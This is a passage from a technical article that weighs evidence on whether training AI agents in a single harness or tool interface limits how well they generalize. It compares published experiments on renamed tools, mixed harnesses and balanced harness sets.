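Liu and colleagues also had a language model update 123 servers in ways that resembled real changes, and gave agents the same 201 tasks before and after the updates. Task fulfillment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. New and modified tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. The models had not necessarily trained on the original servers, so the drop may reflect harder sets of tools as well as lost familiarity. Even so, a model that trained on one version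 of a server may not find the same tools there a year later.

A company that controls both the model and the product can retrain the model when the harness changes. Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle lets Composer follow such changes almost as they happen. A team that runs a downloaded model with other people's MCP servers usually can't retrain it, and depends on the model's ability to adapt.

### The form of the claim that survives

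Training an agent in a particular harness can improve its performance there, sometimes by a large amount when the harness is unfamiliar. This supports the claim that training can match deployment for a specific product, as long as the developer keeps the model and the harness up to date with each other. It doesn't support the broader claim that adopting an open standard makes training resemble deployment.

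Open standards help in a more limited way, by making it easier to match training to deployment. With MCP, a trainer can connect the servers that the finished agent will use and fix their versions. The model API may be even more useful. Many popular harnesses use one of a few API formats, so a trainer can use a proxy such as Polar's to train a model in any of these harnesses without changing their prompts, tools or context rules. Trainers can therefore match deployment without making agents' interfaces uniform.

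## Do uniform interfaces narrow generalization?

Training an agent in a single harness takes less work than training it in many, and the agent may still do well in other harnesses. However, its training reward doesn't ensure this, as a short derivation shows.

### What the reward leaves open

Let *h*₀ be the harness for every training rollout, and *h*₁ another that the agent meets later. (Since *h* now stands for a harness, *s* stands for the history.) At each step of a rollout τ, the model reads a history *s*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. The probability of the whole rollout is

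*P*(τ | π, *h*) = ∏ₜ *E*(*s*ₜ | past, *h*) · π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where π is the policy, and *E* is the probability that the harness and the environment together produce the history *s*ₜ, given everything that has happened in the attempt so far. If *R*(τ) is the reward for a rollout, the expected reward is

*J*(π, *h*) = Σ_τ *P*(τ | π, *h*) · *R*(τ)

Suppose that two policies, *A* and *B*, give each action the same probability after every history that can occur under *h*₀. Every factor in the product is then the same for both, so every rollout is equally likely and

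*J*(*A*, *h*₀) = *J*(*B*, *h*₀)

Under *h*₁ the histories contain different text, and the derivation does not restrict what *A* and *B* do there, so their rewards can differ by as much as the scoring scale allows.

For example, policy *A* might read the tool list and call the tool whose description fits, while policy *B* calls `events_insert` regardless of the list. If the calendar server always uses that name, both policies book the standup and earn the same reward. If another server calls the tool `add_entry`, only *A* succeeds.

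GRPO can't separate the two policies either, because it calculates advantages from rewards. Some versions also penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior, but they measure this on the training histories, where *A* and *B* are identical. Which policy the model learns therefore depends on what it learned earlier and on the algorithm, the data and the path of the updates.

The same reasoning covers anything that stays constant in training, including the subject of the tasks. It also applies to training in several harnesses. Training in ten rules out policies that fail in any of those ten, but some of the remaining policies may still fail in an eleventh. The derivation shows only that a uniform interface *can* hide a narrow policy, and experiments are needed to show how often training produces one.

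*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* also argues that when a test uses the training interface, an agent that has memorized how to call its tools can get the same score as one that understands them.

### Why pretraining might prevent the problem

A pretrained model has already read function calls in JSON, XML, Python and many other formats. Agent training might improve its skill at the tasks without reducing its ability to use different formats. Harnesses also usually describe their tools, so a model that follows descriptions can work out how to use unfamiliar tools.

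The renaming experiment in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* supports both objections for models without agent training. Across 16 environments, replacing the names of actions usually made little difference to these models. On WebShop, the simulated online store, GPT-3.5's score even rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and to 50.5 with meaningless symbols. One exception was GPT-5-mini, which scored 36.2 with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols.

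To find out what training in one harness does to performance in another, one has to compare scores before and after:

gain(*h*) = *J*(after, *h*) − *J*(before, *h*)

If gain(*h*₁) is far below zero, performance in the unfamiliar harness has collapsed. If it is positive but smaller than gain(*h*₀), only part of the improvement has carried over. Comparing only the trained agent's scores in the two harnesses can't distinguish these cases, and a better harness can even raise the score. For example, the personal-assistant agent in *Orchard* solved 59.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and 73.9% after a switch to ZeroClaw, a stronger harness.

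### Imitation and reinforcement learning in one interface

Agents that learn by imitating recorded attempts can become very sensitive to the names of actions. AgentLM-14B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original action names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* also tested four newer models before and after fine-tuning them on attempts from AgentGym, a collection of environments. The table shows their success on ALFWorld's household tasks.

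| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.5% → 30.5% | 7.0% → 10.5% | 5.0% → 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.5% → 46.0% | 25.0% → 31.5% | 27.0% → 13.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% → 51.0% | 47.0% → 36.5% | 52.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% → 55.0% | 49.0% → 44.0% | 45.0% → 36.0% |

With synonyms as action names, the Gemma models kept a small part of their gain from training. Under both kinds of renaming, the Qwen3 models scored 5 to 14.5 points lower than before training. Trained agents sometimes still called actions by their old names, even though the prompt contained the new names and full descriptions. So training can weaken a model's ability to read an unfamiliar interface. The effect depends on the environment. In BabyAI, the trained Qwen3-8B did as well with the new names as with the old ones.

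*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning under closer control. It used programs that rewrite a set of tools without changing the tasks, the underlying actions or the states an agent can reach. One version combines all the tools of a domain, such as a calendar, into a single tool with an argument that selects the operation. A transaction version requires the agent to open a transaction, supply the arguments one call at a time, and then commit. In a discovery version, the agent must look up the available operations and their argument names before calling them.

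They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, either with the original tools only or with a rotation of seven versions. The table gives success rates for some of the twelve versions they tested.

| Version of the tools | Before training | Imitation, original only | Reinforcement learning, original only | Reinforcement learning, seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
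| One tool per class of operations | 66% | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| One tool for everything | 36% | 47% | 47% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 18% | 30% | 62% |
| Discovery | 7% | 2% | 13% | 75% |

Training by imitation with the original tools raised success by 2 points on those tools and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points on the other eleven versions. Reinforcement learning with the original tools raised success by 5 points on them and by an average of 5.8 points on the others. Success did not fall on any of the eleven after reinforcement learning, so there was no narrowing by the before-and-after measure.

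But the model trained on a uniform interface solved only 13% of tasks in the discovery version, while the model trained on seven versions solved 75%. With the original tools, the model trained on seven versions did almost as well as the other. An agent can keep all of its old flexibility and still miss most of what varied training would have taught it. A trainer who tests only with the original tools would not notice the difference.

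It is uncertain why the two training methods differed. Reinforcement learning may change the model less, because it reinforces successful text that the model wrote itself, whereas imitation makes another model's text more probable. Liu and colleagues also found that the losses from imitation depended more on the wording of the demonstrations than on their number, so better-worded demonstrations might avoid some of these losses.

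The experiment also tests the objection that models can learn an unfamiliar interface from its description. Without any training, adding one sentence to the prompt about the calling convention raised success from 7% to 52% in the discovery version and from 36% to 64% with the single combined tool. It had no noticeable effect on the other versions. The right description can replace a good deal of training, but only if the model can follow the convention once it knows it.

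### Five environments, two models

Changing tool names does not change the task, but deployed agents may face new tasks and new interfaces together. Xi and colleagues, from Fudan University, the Chinese internet company Meituan and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, studied this combination in March 2026. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models from September 2024, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time. They then tested each model in all five, with eight attempts per task.

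The smaller model gained an average of 50.7 points in the training environment and 3.3 points in the other four. The larger model gained an average of 41.5 and 3.4 points. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's starting scores and how much each kind of training changed them.

| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
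| WebShop | +57.91 | +2.09 | +7.12 | −2.43 | +12.21 |
| SearchQA | +18.48 | +14.93 | +1.62 | −9.81 | +13.33 |
| TextCraft | +9.71 | +1.00 | +47.25 | +4.94 | +10.95 |
| ALFWorld | +5.72 | −1.60 | +2.50 | +65.44 | +5.91 |
| BabyAI | −18.34 | −1.78 | +5.62 | +1.57 | +21.79 |

Training in one environment usually helped a little in the others, raising scores in 15 of 20 cases. The average gain was 3.4 points, but it falls to 1.7 without BabyAI as a test environment. Scores on BabyAI improved whichever other environment the model had trained on.

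These small gains don't measure the effect of the interface alone, because BabyAI is a grid world and WebShop is a store, with different actions, different rewards and a need for product knowledge. The skills tasks require clearly matter. SearchQA training raised the WebShop score by more than it raised the SearchQA score. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes a shopper's entire request into the search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searches for the important details. The two environments also share an action called `search`, so even this case combines a similar task with a partly similar interface.

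ALFWorld is a better candidate for an interface effect. It returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which doesn't help an agent correct its mistake. Xi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether more helpful error messages would improve transfer.

The most striking result is the fall in the larger model's WebShop score after BabyAI training. Xi and colleagues think that dependence on BabyAI's list of valid actions also weakened the agent's ability to reason over many steps. Other results suggest that the list is not the full explanation. The smaller model improved on WebShop after the same training, and the larger model's scores rose by 5.62 points on TextCraft and 1.57 points on ALFWorld, which, like WebShop, have no such list.

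The kinds of mistakes also suggest that something besides the format went wrong. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify failed attempts. In WebShop, agents that had trained there contradicted themselves or forgot earlier results in 4.3% of their failed attempts, compared with 21.9% for agents that had trained elsewhere. An agent could make such mistakes because it can't pick out what matters on a crowded web page, even if every action it writes is valid.

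One way to test the interface's effect would be to remove the list from BabyAI, repeat the training, and see whether the WebShop score still fell. Another, which needs no retraining, would be to add a list to WebShop at test time. Xi and colleagues ran neither test. Their study is good evidence that training in one environment mostly improves performance there, but weak evidence that the interface is the reason.

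Further training reversed the damage. When the BabyAI-trained model then trained in SearchQA, its WebShop score rose from 10.25 to 33.71, higher than before the BabyAI training. Training in WebShop itself raised the score to 83.60, close to the 86.50 of a model trained only there. Training in WebShop before BabyAI also protected the score, which stayed at 86.38.

### Two developers' accounts

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had run into a similar problem with a larger model, M2. According to the company's *Aligning to What?* (2025), the team at first thought an agent would generalize if it trained with enough tools. They started with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, then added more. Benchmark scores rose, but performance would "plummet" after even a small change, such as a switch to another harness.

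This account from October 2025 gives no figures for the drop and doesn't name the harnesses, so it is unclear whether the added training made M2 worse in other harnesses or just failed to help there. MiniMax concluded that the system prompt, the user's request, the environment and the tools' responses can change as well as the tools themselves. It began to vary all of them in its training data and reports that M2 then did better than expected in harnesses the team had barely considered, but it gives no figures for this either.

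M2 still depended on the harness to keep its earlier reasoning in the history. MiniMax traced many users' complaints about performance to harnesses that discarded this reasoning.

Later results do include numbers. In February 2026, MiniMax reported M2.5's scores on SWE-Bench Verified in three harnesses:

| Harness | MiniMax M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.2% | — |
| Droid | 79.7% | 78.9% |
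| OpenCode | 76.1% | 75.9% |

M2.5 scored 3.6 points lower in OpenCode than in Droid, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.0 points lower, so most of the difference probably comes from the harness rather than from M2.5. MiniMax had used OpenCode to train M2.5, although it presents the results as a test of unfamiliar harnesses. The scores show that a model can perform consistently across harnesses, but they are weaker evidence about harnesses it has never seen.

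*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's report on the whole family, says the company deliberately changed the harness while collecting training data. But MiniMax tested the newer M2.7 on most software benchmarks only in Claude Code, so the report doesn't settle the question for that model.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes more direct tests of transfer. The model has 80 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. During mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, it learned partly from recorded attempts in six harnesses. More training data from one harness steadily improved performance in that harness, but the gains carried over only weakly to others.

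The transfer was also asymmetric. Training on SWE-agent attempts helped moderately in OpenHands, but training on OpenHands attempts helped little in SWE-agent. The Qwen team attributes this to OpenHands being highly specialized for software tasks. If that is right, a general harness is the safer choice when training on only one. The evidence is limited to one pair of harnesses and to training by imitation.

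The same report tests whether models write tool calls in the exact format a product requires. It uses prompts and tool definitions based on coding products such as Cline, OpenCode and Trae, and identifies the five products in its results only by number.

| Model | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 | Product 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0% | 14.0% | 41.8% | 29.8% | 77.0% |
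| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 61.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 85.8% | 86.0% | 100.0% | 82.9% | 24.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.0% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 98.0% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

GLM-4.7, an open model from late 2025, always followed one product's format but never followed another's. Its predecessor followed the second format 24% of the time, so a newer model can be worse at a particular format. The cause might be training on too few formats, as the Qwen team suspects for many models, but confirming this would require knowing how each model was trained. Qwen3-Coder-Next's high scores don't reliably show how well it handles unfamiliar formats, because its developers used in-house benchmarks to optimize it for this kind of work.

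A score of 0% here means that the product could not use the model's tool calls, not that the model couldn't do the work. In the Qwen team's tests on SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-4.7 solved between 70.4% and 74.2% of issues across three harnesses. The harness can matter more on harder tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's score varied by 5.4 points across the same three harnesses on SWE-Bench Verified, but on SWE-Bench Pro it solved 46.0% of issues in one and 32.4% in another.

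The better format can even differ between models. Terminus 2, a harness for command-line tasks, comes in an XML and a JSON version. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-4.7 scored 44.9% with XML and 37.1% with JSON, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 38.8% with XML and 49.4% with JSON. The benchmark is small, so chance may account for part of this, but one version simply being harder can't explain why each model did better with a different one.

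### Newer models

More recent models seem less fragile in ordinary use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (July 2026) compared harnesses on the same tasks with two recent models. The choice of harness changed the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points. Token use differed far more, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens as another, and each harness had its own typical failures. A team that looked only at the pass rate could miss much of the effect of changing harnesses.

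Artificial variations can still cause larger drops. Liu and colleagues tested eleven models on equivalent versions of the same tools, and the success rates of GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each varied by 32 points. Both did worst with versions that presented a large catalog of tools, whereas most of the open models failed with versions that required multi-step procedures. The Qwen3.5 models were the most robust overall. They lost less than 7 points when all the tools were merged into one, but their success rate fell to between 20% and 25% when that tool also required nested arguments.

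The pattern held on existing benchmarks with rewritten tools. Qwen3.5-27B stayed within 10 points of its original score when only the names, descriptions or arrangement of arguments changed. It lost 26 to 67 points on three of the benchmarks when the tools were grouped differently. Commercial coding harnesses mostly offer similar tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, which may be why switching between them reduces performance much less.

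These tests can't show how much of the models' sensitivity comes from uniform interfaces in training, because they measure finished models and the developers' training data isn't public. Developers evidently still think the risk is real. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) warns that training in a single harness may tie a model's strategies to that harness's details, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives a similar warning.

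### When performance collapses and when gains shrink

Both outcomes occur. Collapse is best documented for imitation learning, where Qwen3 agents trained on one set of action names performed worse with any other set than they had before training. Reinforcement learning can also cause it. The *Agent World Model* agent trained with a shortened history did worse with the full history than it had before training. The tasks and tools were the same in both tests, so this result shows dependence on an interface more clearly than the BabyAI and WebShop results do.

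After reinforcement learning, agents more often improve in unfamiliar harnesses too, but by less than in the one they trained in. In *OpenForgeRL*, training in one harness also raised success in two unfamiliar ones, but by much less. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four harnesses, using two ways of calculating advantages. In a fifth harness, the estimated changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The gains in the training harnesses were also below one point, which is too small to show whether improvement carries over.

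The derivation predicts these mixed results, since the effect of a uniform interface depends on earlier training and the learning process. A uniform interface does the most harm when the agent learns by imitation, or when the new interface changes the steps the agent has to take or the history it can see. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, new names or argument layouts did little harm after reinforcement learning. But that training comparison used a model with 4 billion parameters, and the largest model Xi and colleagues trained had 7 billion. No published experiment appears to compare training a frontier model in one interface with training it in many, using the same tasks and amount of computation.

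## Varying the interface behind a common standard

To vary what an agent sees, a trainer has to run the same tasks through many harnesses. A standard reduces this work when it fixes how the training code connects to a harness but not the harness's prompts, tools or history. The trainer then writes the connection once, and each further harness adds little.

### One connection for many harnesses

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects harnesses to training through a proxy at the model API, as Polar does. The framework is about 3,500 lines of code.

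Tools and scoring can also be independent of the harness. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) start MCP servers inside each task's sandbox to supply web search and task-specific tools. OpenClaw and Claude Code can both use these servers, so the shared protocol makes it easier to change the harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes scoring that uses software test results, not traces from a particular harness, so the trainer can run the same task again in a different harness.

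Building many harnesses can also take little work. Bai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write two alternatives to each of the five parts of a base harness. Combining these with the original parts gives 243 harnesses, and their 13,500 training tasks can run in any of these harnesses.

Mixing harnesses in one training run complicates the update. Suppose an agent tries the standup eight times in a harness with clear tool names and succeeds six times, then tries it eight times in a harness with meaningless names and succeeds twice. If GRPO treats all 16 attempts as one group, the mean reward is 0.5, and each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Attempts in the easier harness then have an average advantage of +0.5 and those in the harder one −0.5, only because of the harness. Song and colleagues therefore compare attempts only with others at the same task in the same harness.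 In this example, a success would have an advantage of +0.58 in the easier harness and +1.73 in the harder one, and the average advantage in each harness would be zero.

Harnesses can also get unequal weight by accident, because one attempt may become several training sequences, as in Polar. In the coding runs that He and colleagues describe, the average attempt produced 2.4 sequences. If every sequence counts equally, a mixture will give more weight to harnesses that split attempts into more sequences. Weighting attempts equally in both the advantages and the update raised the best validation score from 35.0% to 38.2%, while doing so only in the advantages lowered it to 33.1%. These runs used a single harness, and the imbalance could be worse in a mixture.

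### Many formats for the same tools

The chat template is one of the easiest things to vary, because a program can rewrite a recorded attempt in another format without running the task again. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on tool definitions and calls in plain language, JSON, XML, Python and TypeScript styles. The team also designed an XML-style format so that the model could write long pieces of code without the escape characters that JSON needs for line breaks and quotation marks.

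The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* includes a controlled test of this variety. The team changed the number of templates but kept the amount of data and the training settings the same. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates. This may be because the model learned to handle formats it had never seen, as the team concludes, or because a larger set of templates is more likely to include one that resembles the benchmark's own format. Testing each model on a format left out of all the training sets would separate the two explanations.

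K2-Horizon, a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, learned from nine combinations of tool-definition and tool-call formats during mid-training. The definitions appeared in JSON, XML or Markdown, and the calls in JSON, XML or XML with type labels. XML and Markdown each made up 40% of the definitions, and plain XML made up half of the calls. The developers then chose Markdown as the default for tool definitions because it used about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON.

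According to *K2-Horizon*, early versions of the code for converting the definitions left out information that the model needed. For instance, an airline-reservation tool referred to a shared description of a passenger, but the compact format omitted that description's fields. The model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, and the call failed. Fixing this bug raised accuracy on single-turn BFCL tasks from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of formats. Such an error can easily be mistaken for a weakness in the model or for evidence that one format is better than another.

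The K2-Horizon developers didn't publish a comparison with a model trained on one format, but they found that their largest model still had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats after reinforcement learning. They added a final round of supervised training partly to address this. Training on nine ways of writing tools and calls therefore didn't prepare the model for every harness, which is unsurprising since harnesses differ in much more than syntax.

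### Rewritten names, arguments and outputs

A trainer can go further by changing a tool's interface without changing what the tool does. For K2-Horizon's search and tool-use data, the developers randomized the names and descriptions of tools, the names and order of their parameters, the layout of results, the instructions and the system prompt. They also had the agent submit its answer through a special tool in some attempts and as text in a set format in others.

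Each task appeared in several such versions. If the standup were one of these tasks, the booking tool might be `events_insert` in one attempt and `add_entry`, which takes the start time before the title, in the next. An agent that always called `events_insert` would be wrong in most of its training examples, so training on this data would favor reading the tool list.

KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding model from the KwaiKAT team, had similar training. Its developers rewrote tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts, and added faults such as missing software, failed commands, cut-off outputs and noisy logs. They wanted the model to keep diagnosing a problem after something went wrong. They distinguish three ways in which an agent can overfit to its harness:

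| Form of overfitting | What the agent depends on | What goes wrong in another harness | Variation meant to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One way of writing actions | The harness can't parse more of its calls | Function calls, code blocks and tags |
| Context structure | The order in which the harness assembles the history | Behavior gets worse when the layout changes | Full history, recent turns only, summaries, shortened outputs |
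| Control flow | The harness's prompts to reflect and its rules for stopping | The agent fails to plan on its own | Anything from a minimal loop to required planning and reflection |

The report gives no failure rates for the three forms, but the earlier experiments with renamed actions, longer histories and unfamiliar procedures show that each can occur. New names did the least damage after reinforcement learning, so trainers shouldn't spend all their effort on renaming tools, even though it is the easiest change to automate.

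Deliberately added faults must also leave the score correct. An agent can learn from a cut-off log to look again, but if the fault also breaks the final test, the agent may lose its reward for correct work. The KwaiKAT team found that about 16% of early training attempts contained a failure of the sandbox itself, and that some of these failures gave the agent the wrong reward. The team reduced the error rate to below 2%.

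KAT-Coder-V2.5's benchmark results can't show whether training it in several harnesses worked, because the team ran all six benchmarks in Claude Code, which was one of those harnesses.

### Whole products as training harnesses

The KwaiKAT team used both white-box and black-box harnesses. Its white-box harness, mini-swe-agent, has a simple loop that never compresses the history, so the record of each attempt is easy to learn from. Its black-box harnesses included Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands, which are closer to what users run.

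Song and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models in a simple white-box loop or in OpenClaw, then tested each model in both. Polar's evaluation lacked this kind of cross-test. The table gives pass@1 on ClawGym-Bench, where agents work with files and other resources in a workspace.

| Model | Tested in the simple loop | Tested in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 41.69 | 45.11 |
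| Trained in the simple loop | 59.90 | 50.33 |
| Trained in OpenClaw | 51.37 | 62.62 |

Each model improved in the harness it hadn't trained in, but scored well below the model that had trained there. The model trained in the simple loop gained 18.21 points in that loop but only 5.22 in OpenClaw. More of the OpenClaw model's improvement carried over, but that model had supervised training first, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

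In another experiment in the same paper, Song and colleagues trained one model in both OpenClaw and Claude Code. They used the same number of attempts per step as when training in either harness alone, so the model got about half as much practice in each. By the end, it matched or slightly outperformed the single-harness models in both harnesses. Practice in one evidently replaced much of the practice in the other. They did not test the mixed model in a third harness, so the result doesn't show that mixing helps with unfamiliar ones.

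*OpenForgeRL* reports an even better result for mixing. A model trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex scored 48.5% in ZeroClaw, while a model trained only in ZeroClaw scored 46.0%. In Codex, the mixed model scored 32.5% and the ZeroClaw-only model scored 16.8%. Because the mixed model had trained in Codex, the Codex comparison shows the benefit of including a harness in training.

*MiMo-V2.6* argues that real products are poorly suited to serve as harnesses for reinforcement learning because they surround the agent with safeguards, multi-step workflows and many instructions. Xiaomi instead built small harnesses from one minimal loop and adapted them to coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. This design also makes it easier to study one mechanism at a time, which is difficult when comparing two products that differ in hundreds of details.

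There may be better ways to use multiple harnesses than simply mixing them. *Harness-S* trains a model to keep the abilities it shows in related harnesses when it works in its original one. Models trained this way did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than models trained with GRPO on a fixed mixture of harnesses.

### Eighteen harnesses out of 243

*Harness Scaling* (Bai et al., October 2026) is the most detailed study of varied harnesses. Bai and colleagues wanted to train on far fewer than the 243 possible harnesses while still including every pair of component versions equally often. For example, meaningless tool names had to appear as often with a summarized history as with a full one.

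Two conditions determine the size of such a set. Any two components with three versions each have 3² = 9 pairs of versions. If every pair appears λ times, the number of harnesses is

*N* = 9λ

A balanced set for *M* components with *L* versions each must also satisfy the Rao bound, a result from the theory of experimental design:

*N* ≥ 1 + *M*(*L* − 1) = 1 + 5 × 2 = 11

The smallest multiple of 9 that is at least 11 is 18, so the set has 18 harnesses. Each version of a component appears in six of them, and each pair of versions from different components appears in two. Any three components have 27 possible combinations of versions, so 18 harnesses can't cover them all.

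The agent tries each training task in two harnesses, on successive training steps. The trainer picks one of the 18 harnesses at random, then adds the one that differs from it in the fewest components, which for this set is always two. If the standup starts in the base harness, for instance, its second harness has different tool names, with decoys, and requires the agent to plan and check its progress every three steps.

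Bai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, for 300 steps each. Besides GRPO, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates advantages with a second model instead of comparing a group of attempts. The table gives average pass@1 over three benchmarks, each run in the held-out harnesses and in Claude Code.

| Model and method | Before training | One harness | 18 harnesses |
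|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 21.89 | 29.81 | 39.04 |
| 4B, PPO | 21.89 | 33.91 | 36.93 |
| 30B, GRPO | 31.40 | 37.29 | 42.78 |
| 30B, PPO | 31.40 | 36.31 | 41.89 |

Training in 18 harnesses outperformed training in one in all four comparisons, but the size of the advantage depended a good deal on the training method. For the 4B model, it was 9.23 points with GRPO, the largest of the four, and only 3.02 points with PPO, mostly because training in one harness worked better with PPO.

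The detailed scores for the 4B model trained with GRPO show where the differences arise. Besides ClawGym-Bench, the benchmarks were JobBench-Easy (professional workflows) and PinchBench (tasks including research, coding and scheduling).

| Benchmark | Test harness | Before training | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGym-Bench | Held-out | 18.08 | 37.33 | 52.78 |
| ClawGym-Bench | Claude Code | 33.90 | 38.96 | 45.37 |
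| JobBench-Easy | Held-out | 7.16 | 10.24 | 13.55 |
| JobBench-Easy | Claude Code | 6.78 | 5.79 | 14.83 |
| PinchBench | Held-out | 32.69 | 45.60 | 56.24 |
| PinchBench | Claude Code | 32.74 | 40.95 | 51.47 |

Training in one harness more than doubled the ClawGym-Bench score in the held-out harnesses. Across both models and both methods, it raised all 12 scores in held-out harnesses and 10 of the 12 in Claude Code. The exceptions, both with GRPO, were the 4B model on JobBench-Easy, which fell from 6.78 to 5.79, and the 30B model on PinchBench, which fell from 51.48 to 50.25. These falls are small enough to be noise. They also occurred in an unfamiliar harness and on benchmarks whose tasks are less similar to the training tasks than those in ClawGym-Bench. Overall, the results look much more like limited transfer than collapse.

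Training in varied harnesses helped less in a real product. On ClawGym-Bench, the 4B model trained in 18 harnesses scored 15.45 points higher than the single-harness model in the held-out harnesses and 6.41 points higher in Claude Code. The held-out harnesses contain the same decoy tools, meaningless names and history rules as the 18 training harnesses, so the model had already practiced with these difficulties. The Claude Code result is therefore a better guide to the improvement a user would notice.

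The measured benefit of variety also depends heavily on which single harness it is compared with. The base harness, used in the tables above, was the weakest of the four that Bai and colleagues tried with the 4B model. In Claude Code, training with several harnesses scored 8.65 points higher than training with the base harness, but only 1.11 points higher than training with the best single harness. In the held-out harnesses, its advantage over the best single harness was still about 5 points. A trainer wouldn't necessarily know in advance which single harness was best, and using several avoids having to guess.

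Training in one complicated product was not a good substitute. Bai and colleagues trained other models through OpenClaw, either with GRPO or by imitating recorded attempts, and tested them in Claude Code:

| Model | GRPO in OpenClaw | Imitation of OpenClaw attempts | GRPO in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 33.38 | 35.08 | 37.22 |
| 30B | 36.28 | 38.08 | 41.20 |

For the 30B model, the advantage over imitation was 8.26 points on PinchBench but almost zero on ClawGym-Bench, where the scores were 49.62 and 49.55. Still, the 18 harnesses, which were easily made variations on one simple program, prepared models for Claude Code at least as well as a real product did.

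Bai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the agents' attempts on six abilities. Training in 18 harnesses helped most with keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors, and less with reading tool outputs. This agrees with the evidence that new procedures are harder for agents than new names or formats.

### Quantity and selection

Bai and colleagues also varied the training set and kept the amount of training the same. The table shows pass@1 for the 4B model with GRPO.

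| Training set | ClawGym-Bench, held-out | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, held-out | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 37.33 | 38.96 | 45.60 | 40.95 |
| Three harnesses | 48.76 | 43.80 | 49.04 | 48.81 |
| 18 at random | 47.90 | 42.78 | 51.28 | 48.74 |
| 18 balanced | 52.78 | 45.37 | 56.24 | 51.47 |

Three harnesses that together contain every version of every component produced about three quarters of the total gain in three of the four columns, and about a third in the fourth. The random set of 18 harnesses did no better overall than these three.

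The balanced set probably does better because it breaks up accidental pairings. With three harnesses, each version of one component always appears with the same version of every other. For example, meaningless tool names might always come with a heavily compressed history, and the agent could learn a single routine for the pair. The balanced set combines those names with each kind of history equally often, while a random set may leave some pairings out and repeat others.

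Training on all 243 harnesses did worse than training on the balanced 18, even though the full set included the test harnesses. One explanation is that the agent got too little practice on each harness. Training on 16 tasks per step for 300 steps gives 4,800 groups of attempts, which is about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only 20 with 243. However, each component version gets about 1,600 groups in both cases, so the amount of practice per harness matters only if the agent needs practice with complete combinations of component versions.

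Another possible explanation is how the trainer pairs harnesses. In the full set, a task's two harnesses differ in one component instead of two, so the agent sees less variation on the same task. The comparison therefore changed both the number of harnesses and the variation within each task, and doesn't show that more harnesses are harmful in themselves. A larger training budget might also reverse the result.

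Training on the same task in more than one harness seems to help. When each task ran in only one of the 18 harnesses, the agent scored 48.21 on ClawGym-Bench in held-out harnesses, compared with 52.78 when each task also ran in the nearest other harness. Repeating the task in the same harness gave 49.76, so a second try explains only part of the improvement. Choosing the second harness at random gave 50.46, and using four harnesses per task gave 49.56. The agent may learn most when it tries a familiar task again under moderately different conditions.

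Together, the ablations suggest that a small set chosen for coverage works better than a large or random one. The KwaiKAT team takes the same view, arguing that diversity matters only along dimensions that help an agent generalize, though it published no comparison. But Bai and colleagues tried only one random set, and each of their scores comes from testing one trained model three times, so differences of two or three points could change if they trained the models again.

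### When one harness is enough

Varying the harness might still be a poor choice for a developer whose agent will almost always run in one product. The ClawGym-Bench results for the 30B model with GRPO allow an estimate of the trade-off. "Home" here means the base harness, which was one of the 18 harnesses and the only one used to train the single-harness model.

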